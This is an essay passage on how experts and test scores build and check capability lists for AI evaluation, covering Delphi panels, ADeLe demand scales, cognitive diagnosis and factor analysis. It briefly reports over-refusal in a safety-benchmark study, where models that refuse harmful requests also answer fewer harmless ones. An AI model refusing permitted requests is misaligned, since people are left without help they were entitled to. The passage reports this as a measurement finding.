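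*The COMET Handbook* warns that pooling everyone's ratings conceals differences between groups, such as patients and doctors, and makes the result depend on how many of each took part. The handbook is a guide to making core outcome sets, which are short lists of results that every trial of a treatment should measure. If a panel had ten clerks and two auditors, the pooled average would mostly reflect what the clerks think. Reporting the two groups separately would avoid this.

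### Counting the votes

Panels need a rule for deciding which entries to keep. A common one uses the item-level content validity index (I-CVI), the share of raters who judge an item relevant. Raters usually score each item on a four-point scale, and the researcher counts a 3 or 4 as "relevant". *Development and evaluation of the content validity, practicability and feasibility*, a study of a dementia assessment, gives 0.78 as the lowest acceptable value for panels of more than five experts, while other researchers use 0.80.

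With 11 raters and a threshold of 0.80, an entry needs nine votes to pass (9/11 = 0.82), since eight are too few (8/11 = 0.73). Because votes are whole numbers, the share of votes an entry actually needs depends on the size of the panel. The last column below assumes that 80% of all experts in the field would approve an entry and that the panel is a random sample of them.

| Raters | Votes needed for 0.80 | Lowest share that passes | Chance that the entry passes |
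|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 74% |
| 10 | 8 | 80% | 68% |
| 11 | 9 | 82% | 62% |
| 14 | 12 | 86% | 45% |
| 20 | 16 | 80% | 63% |

The same entry would probably pass with 11 raters and fail with 14. Lowering the threshold slightly, to 0.78, means a panel of 14 needs only 11 votes, which raises the entry's chance of passing from 45% to 70%.

Some approval may be luck, so researchers sometimes correct for it. *Development and validation of a skin health knowledge, attitudes, and behaviors questionnaire* (2026) sets out the usual formula. If *A* of *N* raters approve an item, the probability of exactly that result from coin tosses is

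P = N! / (A!(N − A)!) × 0.5ᴺ

and the corrected index is (I-CVI − P) / (1 − P). For nine votes out of 11, P is 0.027, and the index falls only from 0.82 to 0.81.

Coin tosses are a poor model of a panel that tends to approve entries, though. If each rater approved 90% of entries regardless of content, an entry would get at least nine of 11 votes about 91% of the time. One way to check for this is to include a few plainly irrelevant entries and see whether the panel rejects them.

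It also helps to ask experts the stricter question of whether each item is essential. The content validity ratio counts only the raters who say yes. If *E* of *N* raters do, the ratio is (E − N/2) / (N/2), which is 0 when half say yes and 1 when all do. The minimum ratio for keeping an item is higher for small panels, where chance has more influence. *Design and psychometric properties of the Persian knowledge, attitude, and practice*, a questionnaire study about microplastics, required 0.62 from ten experts, which takes nine votes, or 90%. With 20 experts the usual minimum is 0.42, which takes 15 votes, or 75%.

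In *Developing and validating a regulatory science competency framework for immune cell therapy*, Lee (2026) asked 20 experts both questions about nine core competencies for people who regulate treatments made from living immune cells. Eight of the nine had a perfect I-CVI, so the relevance ratings barely distinguished between them. One of the eight still fell short on the stricter question, where 14 of the 20 experts voted for it, giving a ratio of 0.40. Lee rewrote it to reduce its overlap with neighbouring competencies, and nobody voted to remove it in the next round.

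The better definition may not have fully settled this disagreement, because the entry's importance rating in the second round was still the lowest of the nine. Some experts may have understood the entry but thought it mattered less. Lee also counted votes to "revise" an entry as votes to keep it, so 100% agreement on keeping it doesn't mean everyone accepted the new wording.

### From 20 competencies to 18

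*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother et al., 2026) used a Delphi panel to make a list, for testing AI systems, of the abilities they need to handle difficult situations in conversations about mental health. The 20 candidate abilities came from research on harm in therapy, reports of AI incidents and clinical frameworks. Fourteen experts, with an average of 14.3 years of experience, rated each candidate for relevance, clarity and distinctiveness.

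| Stage | Changes | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | None | 20 |
| After round one, with 14 experts | Two removed, two merged into one, five added, eight revised | 22 |
| After round two, with 11 experts | Four removed | 18 |

Twelve of the original 20 entries reached consensus in the first round. The additions created a fifth domain, scope management. Its one entry in the final list concerns users who ask for something outside the system's role, such as formal psychotherapy or advice on doses. Other entries cover growing emotional dependence on the AI, pressure to agree with distorted thinking, and suicidal thoughts that a user only hints at.

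All 18 final entries had an I-CVI of at least 0.80, which requires nine approvals if all 11 experts rated them. The loss of three experts made this threshold easier to reach, because an entry with nine approvals would have passed in the full panel of 14 only if all three absent experts had also approved it. The four removed entries would have failed in the full panel too, since an entry with eight approvals would have reached at most 11 out of 14, or 0.79.

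Schmidgall and colleagues give the number of entries they merged and removed but don't name them, so readers can't check whether a useful ability was lost. Some of the remaining entries overlap. "Indirect crisis detection" covers suicidal thoughts expressed through physical complaints or ambiguous language, and "distress minimization detection" covers distress expressed through understatement or physical complaints, so a test writer could put the same conversation under either. The definitions also describe what the user does, such as "disclosing active suicidal intent", and leave the test writer to decide what a good response would be.

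A separate panel of clinicians agreed on a list of 21 safety risks, such as patients who play down a serious symptom. After the panel's first round, the researchers rewrote the definitions so that they no longer assumed what the patient intended. For example, the final definition of playing down a symptom applies whether the patient does it on purpose or because of low health literacy. This is useful because raters can agree more easily on what a patient said than on why the patient said it.

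Schmidgall and colleagues used the two lists to make 256 test cases in which simulated patients hide a crisis, invent symptoms or refuse care. Each case specifies the hidden facts, how the patient applies pressure, and a scoring checklist. The researchers used the cases to compare Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, before and after training on simulated psychiatric interviews. An automated grader scored the results.

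| Failure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Did not send an emergency to urgent care | 30.5% | 12.9% |
| Missed warning signs of serious harm | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Recommended an unsafe treatment | 6.2% | 0.8% |

The list helped the researchers decide what to test, but these figures don't show what caused the failures. A model might fail to send a suicidal patient to urgent care because it didn't detect the hint, or because it detected the hint but dropped the recommendation when the patient objected. Those failures involve different competencies, and telling them apart would require a score for each of the 18 competencies.

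### Leaving out teamwork and leadership

A panel can also exclude an ability that everyone agrees is important. In *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) convened ten experts in general medicine and two in medical informatics to decide what to test in a model acting as a general practitioner. The committee started from competency frameworks for human doctors and, after three rounds of consultation, settled on six main indicators: medical knowledge, diagnosis, decision-making, health management, health economics, and ethics and humanities. These contain 14 narrower indicators, each weighted by importance.

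The committee wanted technical abilities that suited the practical use of language models, so it left out organisational management, leadership and teamwork, in effect giving them a weight of zero.

Li and colleagues then tested ten models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, all of which are now well behind the best systems. On 70 written cases, the best model did about as well as doctors with less than five years of experience, although that group contained only two doctors. No model averaged more than 55.2 out of 100 at taking a medical history from simulated patients. Li and colleagues concluded that the models were not suitable to work as general practitioners without supervision.

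The exclusions do not weaken that conclusion, because a model that omits essential drugs from a treatment plan is unfit to work alone, however well it might cooperate with nurses. The exclusions would matter a great deal, though, if a newer model got full marks. That model would have shown that it could do the clinical work on the list, but not that it could coordinate a patient's care with nurses and specialists. Calling it "as good as a junior doctor" would mean only that it was as good at the parts of the job that the committee had chosen.

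Leaving out leadership is easier to justify than leaving out teamwork. Li and colleagues recommend using models only under the supervision of medical staff, and a supervised model has to report its findings clearly, indicate when it is uncertain and respond to correction. The list includes deciding when to refer a patient, but that is only a small part of teamwork.

Lee, by contrast, kept collaboration and leadership, which the panel rated 4.50 out of 5 for importance but only 3.40 for measurability, the lowest of the nine competencies. Keeping such entries seems the better policy for a capability list, because an evaluator can mark them "not tested" and readers of the results will see the gap. If the list omits them, a high overall score may look like evidence about the whole job.

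### Do panels change people's minds?

Autenrieth's study suggests that experts often don't learn from each other over repeated rounds, even though that is the purpose of the rounds. Ten experts first held a half-day workshop, which led to 48 principles for AI in education. These are about what AI should do rather than what it can do, but the procedure would be the same for capabilities. Next, 23 experts rated the importance of each principle from 1 to 9. Autenrieth counted a consensus if at least 70% gave an 8 or 9 and the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than one point. Twenty-nine of the 48 principles met both conditions.

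In the next round, 17 of the 23 experts saw the group's ratings and reconsidered six disputed principles, which Autenrieth had reworded and illustrated with examples. They reached consensus on two. Across the two rounds, 87.8% of individual ratings stayed the same. Persuasion may have had little to do with the two new agreements, since the wording had changed and six people had left the panel.

Other panels have been similarly stable. In *Strategies to enhance risk communication about medicines in Malaysia*, the median change in rating was zero for 31 of 39 experts. Yet the spread of ratings narrowed for 21 of the 23 strategies rated twice, so a few small changes can make a panel look more united.

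Randomised trials give better evidence about the effect of feedback. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, studied patients and health professionals who were choosing core outcomes or information for three kinds of surgery. Before the second round, half of the participants saw only their own group's ratings, while the other half saw both groups' ratings separately. Seeing the other group's ratings made no difference to how often people changed their own ratings or by how much.

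The feedback people saw affected the results. Patients and professionals who had seen only their own group's ratings agreed on whether to keep 65% to 82% of the items, compared with 74% to 94% among those who had seen both groups' ratings. Between 3% and 22% of items survived under one kind of feedback but not the other. Some of those differences are probably chance, because two random halves of a panel would also disagree about items near the threshold. The closer agreement between patients and professionals is more convincing, since it appeared in all three trials.

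Quirke and colleagues compared a three-round Delphi with a real-time version, in which participants saw the group's ratings as soon as they had entered their own. They randomly assigned 222 parents, clinicians and researchers to the two versions. Few people changed their ratings in either, but 26 of the 92 outcomes ended up with different priorities in the two versions. In the three-round version, 54% of participants completed every round, while 83% completed the real-time version, so uneven dropout may explain part of the difference in priorities. For a capability list, the agreement gained from a third round may not justify losing the experts who drop out.

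On this evidence, panels mostly record what experts already think, but the few ratings that change can decide which borderline entries are kept. It isn't clear from the ratings alone why an expert changed one. A clerk who raises a rating from 5 to 7 and writes "I hadn't thought about overseas claims" has learned something, but a clerk who raises it after seeing that the average is 7 may just be conforming.

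Stable ratings don't prove agreement either, because two opposing camps can both hold their positions. *Global health governance performance during Covid-19, what needs to be changed* reports that only one participant changed any scores in the last round, and treats this as a sign of consensus. But the experts in the Malaysian study would have disagreed about incentives for drug companies even if nobody had ever changed a rating, since a third of them rated these incentives at the bottom of the scale and another third at the top.

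### Vague entries and minority knowledge

One objection to consensus methods is that they favour entries too vague for anyone to reject. All 11 members of a panel would probably approve "good judgement", while a precise entry such as "noticing when two receipts cover the same expense" might lose the votes of three members who rarely see the problem. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, argue that conventional panels drift towards general statements, lose the conditions experts attach to their advice and sideline what only a minority knows.

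Voting does the most damage when the minority has seen something the others could not, because it gives their information no more weight than an eccentric opinion. Suppose a panel consists of ten clerks and one auditor, and only the auditor ever finds out which approved claims were fraudulent. If the auditor alone votes for "recognising signs of forgery", the entry scores 1/11, or 0.09, and is dropped.

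Better rules can reduce both problems. Asking about clarity and distinctiveness as well as relevance, as Schmidgall and colleagues did, lets experts reject "good judgement". Separate thresholds can protect the views of a group with special knowledge. Quirke and colleagues, for example, kept an outcome if at least 70% of the parents rated it highly, even if the panel as a whole did not. The researcher can also show everyone else the minority's reasons, as in *Development of a comprehensive measure of reproductive coercion and abuse* (2026), where the feedback between rounds included dissent and mixed results.

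Speed and Metwally go further and replace the single threshold with four categories that take the experts' reasons into account.

| Category | Ratings | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Strong consensus | At least 75% agree | Shared, and apply generally |
| Conditional consensus | Varied | Point to the same conditions or limits |
| Operational consensus | 67% to 74% lean the same way | The rest have only minor reservations |
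| Divergent | No clear agreement | Incompatible |

This method was tried with two panels of six senior coaches and academics. On endurance training, 132 of 143 items reached one of the three kinds of consensus. On strength and mixed training, 60 of 159 items reached strong consensus, 5 reached operational consensus and 94 reached conditional consensus. A simple 75% agreement rule could have excluded many of those 94, although the experts' reasons were compatible. In a capability list, a conditional entry might read "estimating prices, when no official rate is available".

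The weak point is that one facilitator coded all the reasons and decided whether apparently opposed views could be reconciled. Another facilitator might have found fewer shared conditions. An easy check would be to add the condition to the entry and have the experts rate the new version. "It depends on the context" should not count as a condition, since it would turn almost any dispute into a consensus.

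Some disputes will still be unresolved. For those, the list should give the number of votes on each side, the reasons, and the experts' roles. An evaluator who cares most about fraud can then restore the auditor's entry.

Adding language models to the panel is unlikely to protect minority views. In *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate 166 items that a panel of surgeons had already considered. The surgeons had reached strong agreement on 82 items, moderate agreement on 16 and none on 68. The models ranked the items in a broadly similar order, but 81% to 96% of their answers fell in the top two of five categories. All three endorsed 31 items that fewer than half of the surgeons had supported. The high ratings were partly due to the answer format,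 since requiring a single digit noticeably lowered two models' ratings. A researcher who used such ratings in place of missing experts could still make a disputed entry look agreed.

### What agreement is evidence for

İyigün and colleagues described the surgeons' consensus as a standard of expert opinion, not of clinical truth, and did not count a model's departure from it as an error. The same distinction applies to capability lists. When nine of 11 suitable experts judge an entry relevant, their agreement is evidence of content validity, because they know the work the list is supposed to cover. It is much weaker evidence that the task requires the ability, since the nine may share a mistaken account of their work.

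The index also doesn't cover abilities that nobody listed. Panel members in the psychiatric study could suggest additions, and five entries came from that stage, but they could not suggest abilities they were unable to put into words.

An expert who disagrees with the rest may still be right. The clerk who looks up every rate would be right to vote against estimating as a requirement, even if ten colleagues voted for it. To find out who is right, the researcher could give all 11 the same claims and compare their mistakes. If the clerk who doesn't estimate catches as many bad bills as the others, the task does not require estimating, though doing it without estimating may require patience.

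## Testing a capability list against model scores

Experts may all agree that reviewing a travel claim requires estimating and still be wrong about the task or about AI systems, so test scores are useful as a different kind of evidence. If estimating belongs on the capability list, a model should fail more often as items demand more of it, and the model's results on some of those items should help predict its results on others. Researchers also work in the opposite direction, inferring abilities from the scores of many models. The abilities they find often differ from those on experts' lists.

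### From an entry to a measurement

To measure an entry such as "estimating", a researcher writes a rubric, a scale with a description and a few examples for each level. Someone then uses the rubric to rate each test item's demand level, which is how much of the capability the item requires. The model attempts the items, and the researcher plots its success rate against their demand levels.

For the travel claim, a level 1 item might be "Is $9,000 plausible for one night in a small-town hotel?" and a level 4 item might be "Is $900 plausible for three nights during a conference?" Suppose a model gets 95% of items right at level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 15% at level 4. By the usual convention, its ability is 3, the level at which it succeeds half the time.

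Researchers usually fit a smooth curve to such results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's demand level, and a is how steeply success falls as demand rises. If a is 1, a model with an ability of 4.3 succeeds on 79% of level 3 items and 33% of level 5 items. Psychologists who test people often estimate ability and difficulty together from the answers of many test-takers. With a rubric, the difficulty comes from the item itself, so adding other models to the comparison doesn't change a model's estimated ability.

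A flat curve would count against the entry, because the model's success would not depend on the ratings. A falling curve is weaker evidence for the entry than it looks, because hard items tend to be hard in several ways. For example, a claim that takes a lot of estimating may also be long and in a foreign currency.

### ADeLe's 18 scales and 16,108 items

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to 15 language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They call their set of rated items ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

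Zhou and colleagues based their scales on Hernández-Orallo's 2019 list of 14 abilities. Existing rubrics for that list recorded only whether a task needed an ability, not how much. Zhou and colleagues kept seven abilities that apply to text and split three of them, which gave 11. For instance, they separated understanding a text from writing one because some tasks require only understanding. They also added five kinds of knowledge and two other sources of difficulty.

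| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; mind modelling; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday life |
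| Other difficulty (2) | Atypicality, or how unlikely the item is to have appeared elsewhere; volume, or how long a competent person would need |

Atypicality and volume help explain failures that a tester might otherwise blame on a weak capability, though neither is a capability itself. Volume matters because a model that gets 95% of simple sums right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, even though the sums are all equally hard. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong.

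Each rubric runs from 0 to 5, with three example items per level, and level 5 also covers anything harder. Zhou and colleagues tried to make each level mean much the same on every scale. Their rule of thumb, extended from education statistics, is that roughly one person in ten can solve a level 2 item and one in 1,000 can solve a level 4 item.

Zhou and colleagues took the items from 20 benchmarks in papers from 2024. They chose benchmarks whose answers a program could check and on which models at the level of GPT-4 scored below 75%. Starting with 21,996 items, they removed those that GPT-4o rated as very ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered in the key. They also removed items where two grading models disagreed about whether GPT-4o had answered correctly, and a few that GPT-4o failed to rate properly. This left 16,108 items.

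The ratings also show which abilities the benchmarks require. In a 2026 post, the ADeLe Team compares what 14 of the benchmarks are supposed to measure with what their items require. The overlap was at most 40%, and nine benchmarks had none. One civil service examination is presented as a test of logical reasoning, but its questions also depend considerably on several other abilities.

### Can people and a model apply the rubrics?

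GPT-4o rated every item on all 18 scales, producing 289,944 ratings. To check them, five of the paper's authors rated 50 items per scale, with three people on each item. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means ratings that vary as much as random ones. The raters then met to discuss items on which they differed by two levels or more, and settled smaller differences by majority vote. Zhou and colleagues call this a Delphi consensus, although the raters lacked the anonymity of a standard Delphi panel.

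GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86, with a low of 0.75 for knowledge of applied sciences. Under the usual formula for this index, a rater would score 0.86 by being one level off on about four items in five, or two levels off on one in five. Ratings this accurate can separate easy items from hard ones but are not reliable enough to use individually, since one level is meant to correspond to a tenfold difference in how many people can solve an item. People outside the project might also agree less than its authors did.

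### Reading off a model's abilities

Almost no item requires just one ability, so Zhou and colleagues drew the curve for natural science using only items whose natural-science level was at least as high as their level on every other scale. This leaves out items that are hard mainly for some other reason. However, an item rated 3 for both natural science and logic counts towards both curves, so a model that is weak only at logic will also lose marks in science.

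For Llama-3.1-405B, 3,785 items met this condition. The model answered 62% of them correctly, and its curve crosses 50% at a level of 4.3. If the test contained 500 copies of each level 5 item, the model's average would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

The ability estimates are less secure for strong models, which still solved many items at level 5, the top of the scale. Zhou and colleagues assumed that success would fall to zero at level 20 and gave that point half the weight when they fitted each curve. Any ability estimate above 5 therefore depends heavily on this assumption.

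Across the 15 models, knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason step by step did better at logical and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, at mind modelling, though this last result comes from only about 300 items. Even the largest models tested are now well behind the best systems.

### Predicting success on new items

If the demand levels capture what makes items hard, they should help predict which new items a model will get wrong. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on the model's past answers to predict success from an item's 19 numbers. The classifier did not use the model's 18 estimated abilities.

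They compared this classifier with two others that used the text of the question. One averaged the embeddings of the question's words, and the other was a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned for the task. The figures below are the probability that a classifier gives a higher forecast to an item the model being evaluated gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing would score 0.50, as would forecasting the model's average accuracy for every item.

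| Items to predict | Demand levels | Word averages | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels did no better than the trained Llama, but they took four seconds of computing per model instead of 300 hours. They did better on unfamiliar material. On new benchmarks, their predicted probabilities were also closer to the actual success rates, with an average error of 0.04 compared with 0.12 for Llama.

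However, the demand levels' advantage over Llama varied on new benchmarks. They scored 0.83 to Llama's 0.74 for GPT-4o, but only 0.71 to 0.70 for o1, the strongest model tested. Zhou and colleagues explain this partly by a shortage of items hard enough to challenge the best models. If they are right, the same items would be even less useful for today's systems. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that the first version predates much stronger models and agents.

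The predictions also don't show that all 18 dimensions are needed, since six of them predicted success about as well as the full set. The ADeLe Team reports that the initial choice of taxonomy is "not that relevant", provided that researchers build predictive models and select the dimensions that matter. The results are therefore good evidence for rating items by what they demand, but much weaker evidence for this particular list.

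Researchers have since reused the rubrics to rate workplace tasks, and some of the ADeLe researchers have extended the method. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* reports that capabilities and propensities together predict success better than either alone. But the researchers had pushed the models towards traits such as risk aversion and written easy items on which those traits determined the answer, so propensities would probably improve predictions less on ordinary work.

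### How one wrong entry changes a diagnosis

A simpler way to link items to capabilities is to record only whether each item requires each capability. The resulting table, called a Q-matrix, has a row for each item, a column for each capability, and a 1 wherever the item requires the capability. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) traces the Q-matrix to Tatsuoka's 1983 work and says the main obstacle to using it widely is having to build it by hand.

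Inferring capabilities from such a table is called cognitive diagnosis. Under the simplest rule, test-takers who have every capability an item requires answer it correctly except for an occasional slip, and all others answer it wrongly except for an occasional lucky guess. In the invented example below, a model fails three items about travel claims.

| Item | Finding a detail | Judging a total | Model's answer |
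|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Give the check-out date in a six-page claim | 1 | 0 | Wrong |
| 2. Say whether the hotel bill in a six-page claim is plausible | 0 | 1 | Wrong |
| 3. Say which of two six-page claims has the less plausible hotel bill | 1 | 1 | Wrong |

The experts who filled in this table made a mistake in item 2. The model has to find the bill before judging it, so the 0 should be a 1.

Leaving slips and guesses aside, the experts' table implies that the model has neither capability, because it failed item 1, which needs only finding a detail, and item 2, which supposedly needs only judging a total. With item 2's entry corrected, all three items require finding a detail, so a model that can't do that would fail all of them even if it were excellent at judging totals.

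The problem remains even if we allow for slips and guesses. Suppose the model slips 10% of the time, guesses correctly 20% of the time, and before the test had a 50% chance of having each capability, independently of the other.

| Chance that the model has the capability | Experts' table | Corrected table |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a detail | 10% | 6% |
| Judging a total | 10% | 47% |

A developer using the experts' table would probably try to improve the model's judgement of totals. But the corrected table gives 47% for this ability, close to the 50% before the test, so the test revealed almost nothing about it.

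Item 3 alone has the same weakness. A model that can't find details, a model that can't judge totals and a model that can do neither each have an 80% chance of getting it wrong. After a wrong answer, these three explanations are equally likely, at 32% each, with a 4% chance that the model has both capabilities and made a mistake. More items of the same kind would not distinguish between the three. A better item would put the bill in the question: "Is $900 for three nights in a small town plausible?" A correct answer would raise the 47% to 80%.

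The rule for combining capabilities also matters. If a clerk can either recognise high bills from experience or look up every rate, the table needs an "or" rule, so that a model is expected to fail only if it can do neither.

In studies of AI, the table of skills each item needs may come from experts or from another model. *From Scores to Skills* (2025), which diagnoses financial language models, used experts. *SkillEval* (2026) had GPT-4o mini list the skills for each item and then merged similar ones. With 100 merged skills, 36% had fewer than ten items, which is little evidence for a diagnosis.

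Long lists also make the calculation harder. Because a model either has or lacks each capability, every capability added to the list doubles the number of possible profiles. With 18 capabilities, there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this growth makes the traditional methods unworkable for large tests.

An algorithm can adjust the table to fit the answers better, but *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* (2026) notes that the algorithm can't explain why test-takers make their errors. With enough models, an algorithm might find that item 2 behaves like item 3, but someone would still have to read item 2 to see that the bill is buried in a long form.

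### Looking for abilities in the scores

Factor analysis starts without such a table. The researcher gives many models the same tests and calculates how strongly each pair of tests correlates. If models that do well on one arithmetic test also do well on another, a shared ability might explain it. The researcher then looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for all the correlations.

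A test's loading on a factor is the strength of the link between them. If one factor explains everything that two tests have in common, and their loadings are 0.9 and 0.8, the tests should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often run the same analysis on random numbers and keep only the factors stronger than those the random numbers produce.

*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extremes. Each benchmark could measure its own ability, unrelated to the rest, or one general ability could explain everything the benchmarks share. Any taxonomy with several broad entries predicts something in between.

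A person has to name each factor by looking at which tests load on it and deciding what those tests have in common. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) treats models like people taking a test, but stresses that the analogy is mathematical, not cognitive.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two early studies that reached different results. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Burnell, a cognitive scientist, had labelled each task with the capability it seemed to require. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac tried factors from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, including fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing. These did not fit the models' scores, and a simpler arrangement with a general factor fitted better. Both studies used models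 that are now several generations old.

More recent studies also disagree about the number, including *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026).

| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 general benchmarks | One dimension explains 90% of the variation |
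| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 general benchmarks | One factor explains 75% |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 | 8 safety benchmarks | Three factors explain 77%; one explains 47% |

The choice of tests accounts for part of the difference. In the safety study, models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests did worse on a test of answering harmless ones. That pattern looks more like a tendency to refuse than an ability, and general benchmarks would not reveal it.

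The choice of models also affects the correlations between scores. If researchers tested children aged five to fifteen on vocabulary, arithmetic and running, the scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at all three. Vocabulary and running would still be separate abilities. Similarly, larger and newer language models tend to do better at almost everything, so a sample that mixes small, old models with large, new ones will tend to produce a strong general factor.

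Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that all the models have equally, because it works only from differences between them. The ADeLe Team uses this to explain why the number of factors keeps changing. Human abilities have a fairly stable structure, but the population of AI systems changes every few months, and an ability that separated last year's models may be common to all of this year's.

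### Do models show the same structure as people?

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a grouping of abilities from psychology holds for language models. The researchers converted 13 psychological tasks to text and gave them to 54 models that anyone can download. The tasks came from research on working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory (memory for particular events), social reasoning and metacognition. In one working-memory task, 2-back, the model sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier.

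If "working memory" is a single ability in models, a model's scores on two working-memory tasks should help predict its score on a third, beyond what its general level predicts. Hou and colleagues predicted the scores of each family of related models using only data from the other families. Adding a model's scores on other tasks in the same group reduced the error by 3%, but the uncertainty range ran from a 6% increase to a 6% reduction. They also tried all 600,600 ways of sorting the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and about 15% did at least as well as the groups from psychology.

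The test could also have found nothing because it was too weak, so Hou and colleagues tried it on simulated scores with groups about as strong as those in a sample of 345 people. In 97 of 100 simulations, the true groups beat at least 95% of the random ones. The real scores therefore probably don't contain groups of that strength, though the test could have missed weaker ones.

The models' scores had two main dimensions. One explained 39% of the variation and was closely related to model size. The other changed considerably when the researchers resampled the model families.

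Models and people also made different errors. In the 2-back task, models wrongly reported a match for 33% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. In a version of the Stroop task, which requires naming a colour while ignoring a conflicting colour word, the conflict reduced the models' accuracy from 93% to 56% and people's from 98% to 93%. The nine largest models were much closer to people on the Stroop task but not on 2-back.

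It is less clear that abilities are grouped differently in models and people. In the sample of 345 people, tasks from the same group correlated more strongly with each other than with tasks from other groups, by 0.16 on average. In the models this difference was −0.02, but the uncertainty was large enough that models and people may not differ.

Turning the tasks into text also changed what they measured. The models could see the earlier letters and word lists throughout, so the "memory" tasks mostly tested finding and using information, not retaining it. In a betting task meant to test metacognition, 37 of the 54 models always placed the same bet. Only three models reasoned before answering, and Hou and colleagues tested no closed commercial systems. The study is a good reason not to assume that scores on human tests can be averaged into a "working memory" level for a model, but, as Hou and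 colleagues acknowledge, it can't show that models lack working memory.

Haznitrama and colleagues found a more specific difference in a search task where a player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid reopening empty ones. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 without a record of their moves and 0.98 with one. Several models scored close to zero on the hardest picture version, even with the full record. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember information, while models struggle to use information they already have.

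If that is right, a taxonomy for AI should separate retaining information from using it. But the models may have misread the pictures. In one comparison, adding a text description that contained no new information about the game raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99. If so, the list would need an entry for reading images, and splitting working memory in this way would not help.

### The same scores under different theories

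Jo and Wilson argue that evaluators should state a theory of capability before they interpret scores. Anyone who treats a score as evidence of ability already assumes some relation between the two, and different assumptions can lead to different conclusions. Jo and Wilson describe five such theories, all originally developed for people.

| Theory | What a high result means | What the evaluator needs besides the answers |
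|---|---|---|
| Classical test theory | A high average score | Nothing |
| Item response theory | Success on difficult items | The difficulty of each item |
| Cognitive diagnosis | Mastery of particular skills | A Q-matrix |
| Bayesian skill network | Mastery of skills that may depend on each other | A Q-matrix and a map of the dependencies |
| Response-time model | Ability together with speed or effort | The time or computing used per item |

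Averages are by far the most common, and they treat every question as equally informative. Jo and Wilson applied the first four theories to seven small open models on eight language and reasoning tasks. One model had the same accuracy on two tasks, but item response theory gave it a lower ability estimate on one because its questions were easier.

The two skill-based theories produced different scores for social reasoning. In the cognitive diagnosis, poor results on a film-recommendation task could lower only the social reasoning score. The Bayesian network included an extra skill, world knowledge, that could also explain those errors, and it gave the models markedly higher social reasoning scores from the same answers. An expert who adds or removes one capability can therefore change a model's score on another.

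Averages and item response theory put the models in mostly the same order, and most of the skill estimates were similar. The choice of theory seems to matter more for claiming that a model is weak at a particular skill than for deciding which model is better overall.

Jo and Wilson also point out that theories made for people usually treat errors as random. Language models' errors often depend on the wording of the question or the settings, so repeating a question in the same words won't average them out. Jo and Wilson recommend an "evaluation card" that explains what a higher score means, which skills the tasks are meant to involve, and which sources of variation the evaluator averaged over or held fixed. It should also report whether the conclusions hold under other plausible theories.

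One objection is that benchmarks are engineering tools that only need to be quick and roughly track progress. Another is that predicting real-world results matters more than interpreting scores. Both are reasonable in some cases. A developer who wants to know whether a new version answers more questions correctly may need only an average. But someone who reports that a model is "weak at social reasoning" has relied on a list of skills and a table linking them to the test items, and readers can't assess the claim without seeing both.

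### What a mismatch refutes

Suppose experts list two separate capabilities, finding a detail and judging a total, but factor analysis finds only one factor. The invented scores below show how both findings could be right.

| | Finding a detail | Judging a total |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 10% |
| Model B | 70% | 30% |
| Model C | 90% | 50% |

The two columns correlate perfectly, so a single factor explains all the differences between the models. But every model scores 40 points lower on judging totals than on finding details. A forecast based on each model's average would be 20 points too low for finding details and 20 points too high for judging totals. The experts' distinction therefore helps predict which items a model will fail, even though it doesn't distinguish one model from another.

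A task can require both capabilities even if the analysis finds fewer factors than the list has entries, because factors describe how models differ, not what the task requires. The capabilities also may not always improve together. If a developer trained the next model mainly on judging totals, the single factor might split in two.

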